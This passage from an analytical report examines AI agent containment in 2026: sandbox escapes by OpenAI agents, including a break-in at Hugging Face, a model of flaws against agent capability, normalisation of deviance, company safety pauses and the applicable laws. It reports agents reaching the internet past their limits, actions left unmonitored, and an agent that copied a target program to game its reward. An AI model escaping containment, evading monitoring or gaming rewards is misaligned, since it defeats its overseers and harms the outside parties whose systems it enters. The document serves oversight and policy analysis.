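However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face case, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The best evidence for this view comes from early July, when OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and its agents found another within days. The break-out exercise that OpenAI ran while training was paused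 and the outside review also found flaws that OpenAI's engineers had missed, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored.

Part of this follows from Montel's own account. If agents exceed their limits by routes that developers failed to anticipate, an agent that finds more routes will exceed them more often. The claim that security would have worked if properly applied also assumes that organisations can apply it properly everywhere. OpenAI's technical report explains that they often don't, because gaps open when people make several changes over days or weeks that seem unrelated to each other and to security.

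A simple model shows how the two views fit together. Suppose a system has several unnoticed flaws, and in each run an agent has a small chance of finding and using each one. The number of runs in which the agent gets out is then roughly the number of flaws times that chance times the number of runs.

| Runs out of a million that get out | Agent finds a given flaw once in 100,000 runs | Agent finds a given flaw once in 10,000 runs |
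|---|---|---|
| 50 flaws | About 500 | About 5,000 |
| 5 flaws | About 50 | About 500 |

Ordinary security work removes flaws, which moves an organisation down the table, while a more capable agent moves it to the right. Removing nine in ten flaws offsets a tenfold improvement in the agent. To offset the next tenfold improvement, the organisation must remove nine in ten of the remaining flaws, which tend to be harder to remove.

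Better agents also help defenders. OpenAI used its own agents to look for flaws before restarting training, and a developer can give such agents the source code and a head start. The success of this approach depends on whether the developer finds and repairs flaws faster than people introduce new ones. Barriers that an agent can't alter from inside, such as a missing network cable, also don't weaken in the way the table assumes.

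Capability may not be the only cause either. OpenAI found that in one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for the results. In one case, an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. A developer that stops rewarding such conduct could end up with a more capable agent that does it less often. The regression in GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this is difficult but doesn't show that it is impossible.

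On balance, ordinary security explains more of the cases, but growing capability better explains the most serious one. An organisation whose agents do routine work with narrow permissions can get most of the benefit from measures like those Saltzer and Schroeder described. A developer testing its most capable model with safeguards removed can't count on that, because the sandbox is nearly its only barrier and the agent inside is unusually good at finding flaws. It would make more sense for the developer to strengthen containment whenever it removes other safeguards.

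### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is the rate of out-of-scope actions per run in customer use, for successive models under the same limits. A flat or falling rate as models improved would support the view that ordinary security is enough, while a rise would support the view that it is not, provided the limits had stayed the same.

Developers should publish attempts as well as completed actions. Suppose two successive models work behind the same barriers:

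| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million runs | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share the barriers stop | 99% | 95% |
| Completed actions per million runs | 10 | 25 |

Training has halved the number of attempts, but completed actions have risen two and a half times because the newer model succeeds more often. A developer that reported only attempts would announce an improvement.

Detecting changes in the rate of rare events takes many runs. If out-of-scope actions doubled from one in 10,000 runs to two, a company would need about 235,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. A deployer with 10,000 tasks a day would need 24 days per model. A small accounts department would never collect enough runs alone, but OpenAI's internal coding agents produce enough to measure far rarer events.

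A fair comparison also requires giving the old and new models similar work. Customers tend to give a better model harder jobs, which lead to more attempts, so the rate might rise because of the work rather than the model. A deployer could avoid this by assigning each incoming task to one of the two models at random. The monitor also has to catch the same share of both models' actions. Otherwise, a model that hides more would seem to have improved. Planted test cases can check this, but only for the kinds of action people have thought to plant.

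Investigations of single incidents would help to explain the rates. According to The Decoder, METR wants each investigation to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower reports could come first.

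To inform this dispute, such reports could also record whether a measure that was already standard practice would have stopped the agent. Reviewers should judge this without knowing how the incident ended, because nearly every flaw looks obvious afterwards. If the share of incidents that standard measures would have stopped fell from one generation of models to the next, organisations would have good reason to stop relying on those measures alone, even if the total number of incidents was also falling.

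## Whether organisations keep their safeguards, and what the law requires

Organisations sometimes stop using even safeguards that would prevent most incidents, and they usually do so gradually rather than in a single decision. For example, a clerk might put off a review because it is the end of the month, then put it off for longer the next month because nothing went wrong.

### How departures become normal

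The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster that killed all seven crew members in January 1986. People depart from a rule and no harm follows, so they do it again. After enough repetitions, they no longer see it as a departure.

Engineers found that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, during flights. They recorded the erosion openly, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the risk was acceptable. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in freezing weather. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by then the engineers had to show that a flight was unsafe, rather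 than someone having to show that it was safe.

The shuttle's 24 previous flights without a disaster were weak evidence of safety. By the rule used earlier for test runs, they show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a disaster was below about 12% per flight. Even that figure holds only if the next launch resembled the earlier ones, and it took place in much colder weather.

In Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe. Adding rules may therefore not help, because people can follow every rule and still gradually come to accept more risk.

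The American office with the invoice agent could drift in the same way. Under the looser limits described earlier, a review every seven days keeps the possible loss to $70,000. If the review slips to every two weeks, the possible loss rises to $140,000, and at every thirty days it reaches $300,000, more than four times the original amount, without anyone having decided to accept the extra risk. The agent's record may even look cleaner, because errors in unreviewed payments aren't found.

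### Testing the idea on AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show four mechanisms that preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. Much of their evidence has another possible explanation.

| Mechanism | What Barkett and colleagues cite | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China | Competition also punishes a company for a public accident |
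| False assurance from past success | Developers treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety | Uneventful use is some evidence, if the next model is similar |
| Structural secrecy, where the division of work keeps warnings from people who could act | Safety researchers resigned and criticised their employers | Researchers who are satisfied have less reason to speak publicly |
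| Weakening of independent oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | AI companies had little outside oversight to weaken, and have admitted more evaluators since September |

Beyond the analogy, the evidence is thin. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters that were well documented, and accept that these cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. The Berkeley researchers had the opposite problem, because they started with organisations that had good safety records. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same dynamics in every industry. But the review covered studies that applied Vaughan's concept, so it was likely to find those dynamics.

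They offer no interviews, internal records or measurements of their own about AI companies. They concede that "consistency is not proof", since the same facts would fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They mention the Hugging Face break-in, but it shows only that a safeguard failed, not that anyone had become used to ignoring the rules.

The weeks before the break-in fit Vaughan's account better. In May, OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to, and in June the staff on call let an evaluation continue after an alert. The company had also tended to treat such behaviour as a research question. As with the O-rings, people noticed an anomaly and put it in a familiar category. But this happened over weeks rather than years, and a single misjudged alert would look much the same. OpenAI could learn more by checking its records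 for how many similar alerts staff had dismissed before and whether they were dismissing them faster.

Barkett and colleagues suggest another test but have not yet carried it out. Researchers would compare successive versions of each company's safety policy and record what changed and what had happened just before. If a company is learning, its changes should follow new safety information and make the thresholds stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and make the policy more permissive. The events of 2026 are too few for a proper study, but they allow a rough attempt.

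### A commitment withdrawn

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported the change as an easing of restrictions to avoid slowing down. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

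This counts as drift under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because the policy became more permissive and the change concerned competition. It fits Vaughan's own account less well, because Anthropic published its revision and critics could read and attack it, whereas nobody at NASA announced that eroded seals were now acceptable.

Anthropic's reasoning was that if one careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Some invented numbers show when this would be right. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then

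1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 7.8%. But if the other four hurry to win its customers and the risk from each rises to 2.5%, the chance returns to 9.6%, so the pause has not reduced it.

However, the old promise applied when Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, and its own risk would then probably be higher than its rivals'. If its risk were 6%, pausing would reduce the total from 13.3% to 9.6%, even if the rivals hurried. So the argument for dropping the promise is weakest in the cases the promise was meant to cover, unless rivals respond to a pause by becoming much more reckless, and nobody has measured how they respond.

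### What the pauses covered

Within six months, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. OpenAI paused more of its work, and did so twice.

| Pause | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, after the incidents it disclosed in July | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, some in-house tests, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September |
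| OpenAI, September | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October, without internet access |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company's research. During the summer pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards. When it restarted the large run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's in-house tests stopped only briefly, while the higher-risk training stopped for several weeks.

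OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required the slowdown. In that case, OpenAI kept a voluntary commitment even though it meant slowing work on its own model. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The company could be applying what it has learned or gradually weakening its safeguards. One way to check is to ask whether the new version would still have required the August slowdown.

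OpenAI paused training in September after a second escape, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, attributed to insufficient upgrades after the first. OpenAI's safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the escape. But according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

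OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for serious alerts, introduced in August, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. If the rule applied to this alert, the delay was five times the limit. This looks more like inexperience than drift, because the procedure was a month old and did not yet work, whereas drift would mean that people had stopped following an established one. It would become drift if long delays continued and staff stopped reporting them as failures. OpenAI did not treat this delay as normal. It permanently abandoned the affected run, even though the run's grading had correctly penalised the behaviour.

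OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and teams trying to break out had to do further testing. Training and internal use resumed eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

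Each company decided for itself when to resume, and OpenAI's announcements name no person or committee that made the decision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" review and oversee its safety determinations. Outsiders cannot tell from that wording whether either body approved the October restart. A rule requiring two named people to sign off on a restart would settle the question with very little effort.

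The ban on internet access is the strictest change from these pauses. After July, OpenAI reduced its research systems' outside connections but kept a few for administrative purposes. Its own testing agents later found flaws in almost all of the services involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The ban will last until the company thinks its safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which improvements would justify restoring access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Without a written criterion, a research team that needs live data can ask for one exception and then use it as a precedent when asking for another.

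All three pauses look like learning under the proposed test, because they followed new safety information and made the rules stricter. But they also came when journalists, governments and customers were watching, and Vaughan's process takes hold in quiet years. Monitoring is expensive, and after a long period without an incident, somebody will suggest cutting it to save money.

### What the rules require

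A law can require a company to keep a safeguard it would prefer to drop. Several laws now cover AI developers or deployers, though legislators wrote few of them with agents in mind. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy agents, explains that comprehensive laws such as the EU AI Act divide duties by role. The developer typically has to test the system, document it and provide instructions. The deployer decides how to use the system, follows the instructions and informs the people affected.

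The table shows the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Safeguards | Who must comply | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, a way for people to oversee and stop the system; deployers must assign competent overseers, monitor use and keep logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
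| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for the most capable models, also adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Model providers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework that covers internal use, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Developers of the largest models, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
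| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | Large developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, AI amendment to the Human Rights Act | Notice to workers, no discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions | Employers | 1 January 2026 | Remedies under state civil rights law |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Six companies that signed | 29 September 2026 | None |
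| Singapore, IMDA framework | Limits, monitoring and human approval | Any organisation that uses agents, voluntarily | January 2026, revised in May | None |
| UK, existing financial rules | A named senior manager for each area of the business, good outcomes for retail customers | Financial firms | 2016 for banks' managers, 2023 for the customer duty | Fines without a fixed limit, bans for individuals |

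The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, before most of them had taken effect. They had been due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. They are the only binding rules in the table that specifically require logs and a way to stop a system.

Even when they apply, they won't cover the manufacturer's invoice agent. The Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, but not paying suppliers. The manufacturer could legally run its agent with no log and no off switch. An agent that screened job applicants would fall under the Act, and also under the Illinois amendment if the employer were in Illinois.

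The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. If a bank breaks a rule because its agent made wrong payments, the FCA can act against the senior manager responsible for that area, but it has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This is the only rule in the table that can end the career of the person who approved the agent. It is not fully clear what counts as reasonable, and in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI.

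California requires large AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks and can fine them for failing to follow them. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state can enforce a promise to pause only until the developer removes it. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. Nothing suggests that this was why Anthropic dropped its commitment, but the next company to write such a policy will know about the law when it does so.

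### Internal use and testing

The law is weakest before AI systems reach customers. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the best-known incidents of 2026 happened at this stage. OpenAI, for example, attributes the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a research model used only internally.

The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A cyber evaluation in a sandbox seems to fall under this exclusion. A court would have to decide whether it still does once the agent has left the sandbox and entered another company's systems. Other laws, such as those on computer misuse and data protection, could apply to the break-in, but they don't regulate how a developer runs its tests.

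California's law requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The duty to report incidents is much narrower. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and model theft that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

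No one has reported that the Hugging Face break-in injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI could argue that California did not require it to report the incident. The same argument could apply to the Medicare files, which Australian authorities heard about after three months. California's definition leaves out nearly all near misses, which are the events people in aviation learn most from.

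New York's shorter deadline may not help much either, because the governor's office described it as 72 hours from when a company determines that an incident has occurred. A company that treats strange behaviour as a research matter, as OpenAI did with the German wiki, may never make that determination.

None of the rules in the table requires a developer to get an authority's approval before it resumes paused training, and they contain little about the deployer of an ordinary agent. Mayer Brown suggests covering deployers by contract, with an authorised action profile that lists the agent's purpose, the systems it may access, and the actions it may take alone, may take with approval, or may never take. If the manufacturer's contract included such a profile, the agent's use of a credential that the profile did not allow would be a breach of contract rather than a matter of opinion. The profile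 would not help a supplier involved in a wrong payment, because the supplier did not sign the contract.

### Enforcement so far

Some of these rules have not yet taken effect, so nobody could have enforced them. New York's law begins in January, and the EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August.

An early dispute in California shows that it may be hard to hold a company to its own framework. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, partly because it interpreted the framework differently. A regulator judging such a dispute has to interpret a document that the company wrote and can change.

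The strongest government action of the year came from outside the laws in the table. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way past their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it. The order showed that a government can get a model switched off quickly, but it is a poor template for routine enforcement because it disrupted every customer and gave other developers no rule to follow.

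On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

### Binding rules, promises and liability

Binding rules have an advantage over promises because they also apply to rivals. Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment was that others would not stop. If a law made all five developers in the earlier example pause under the same conditions, none could gain customers by carrying on. This may be why some companies ask for rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In a separate post, OpenAI says companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. It is easier for a company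 to support a rule it already follows, but such a rule still binds its rivals.

A penalty has to be large enough to deter developers from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion can save €50 million by skipping a safeguard. The EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, so skipping the safeguard would lose the developer money on average if the chance of that fine were above about 8%. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not change the decision even if it were certain, though publicity or a large number of separate violations might.

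A rule can also require the wrong safeguards. Companies learned only this year which safeguards fail against agents that look for gaps, and a law written in 2024 could hardly have anticipated this. Singapore revised its voluntary framework four months after publishing it, while the EU spent the same period arranging a delay. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is still drafting detailed technical standards for identifying and stopping agents, although Biometric Update reports that the World Bank has advised governments not to wait for standards to mature. Broad pre-release requirements could also burden small developers and hold up legitimate security research.

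Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes a narrower rule, which Biometric Update summarises. Extra duties would apply only where a model has serious cyber capability and people could foreseeably be exposed to it. The developer would then have to notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and restrict access. Fusco wants the assessment to cover the model as it will be deployed, and to be repeated after updates or safeguard failures. That would suit agents well, because their risk depends heavily on their permissions. But a duty tied to release would come too late for a test like the one in July.

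Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the company and makes it pay for the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $40 million of expected harm a year, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would save money by buying it. If the company expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage, because some victims can't prove their case or never learn what happened, the safeguard saves it $10 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs.

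Liability is hard to apply to agents because victims first have to find out whose agent it was, which took Hugging Face and OpenAI several days of investigation between them. A near miss produces no damages, and liability comes too late for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Liability works best for an ordinary deployer whose agent makes a wrong payment of a known size to somebody who can complain. The binding rules mostly don't cover these cases.

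Countries also disagree about who should enforce safeguards. In September, 22 leaders signed a call for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. Singapore has since proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, without settling whether an international body could enforce it.

A reporting rule would need less agreement than any of this. It could require developers to report, within a fixed number of days of the first alert, any case in which an agent goes outside its authorised scope and reaches someone else's system. The duty would apply whether or not anyone was hurt, and whether the agent was in training, testing or use. Companies would not need to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and couldn't avoid the duty by calling an incident research. Barkett and colleagues recommend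 a confidential, no-blame reporting scheme modelled on aviation's, which would encourage staff to report more. The two could run side by side, with the company obliged to report the event and its employees protected when they explain how it happened.
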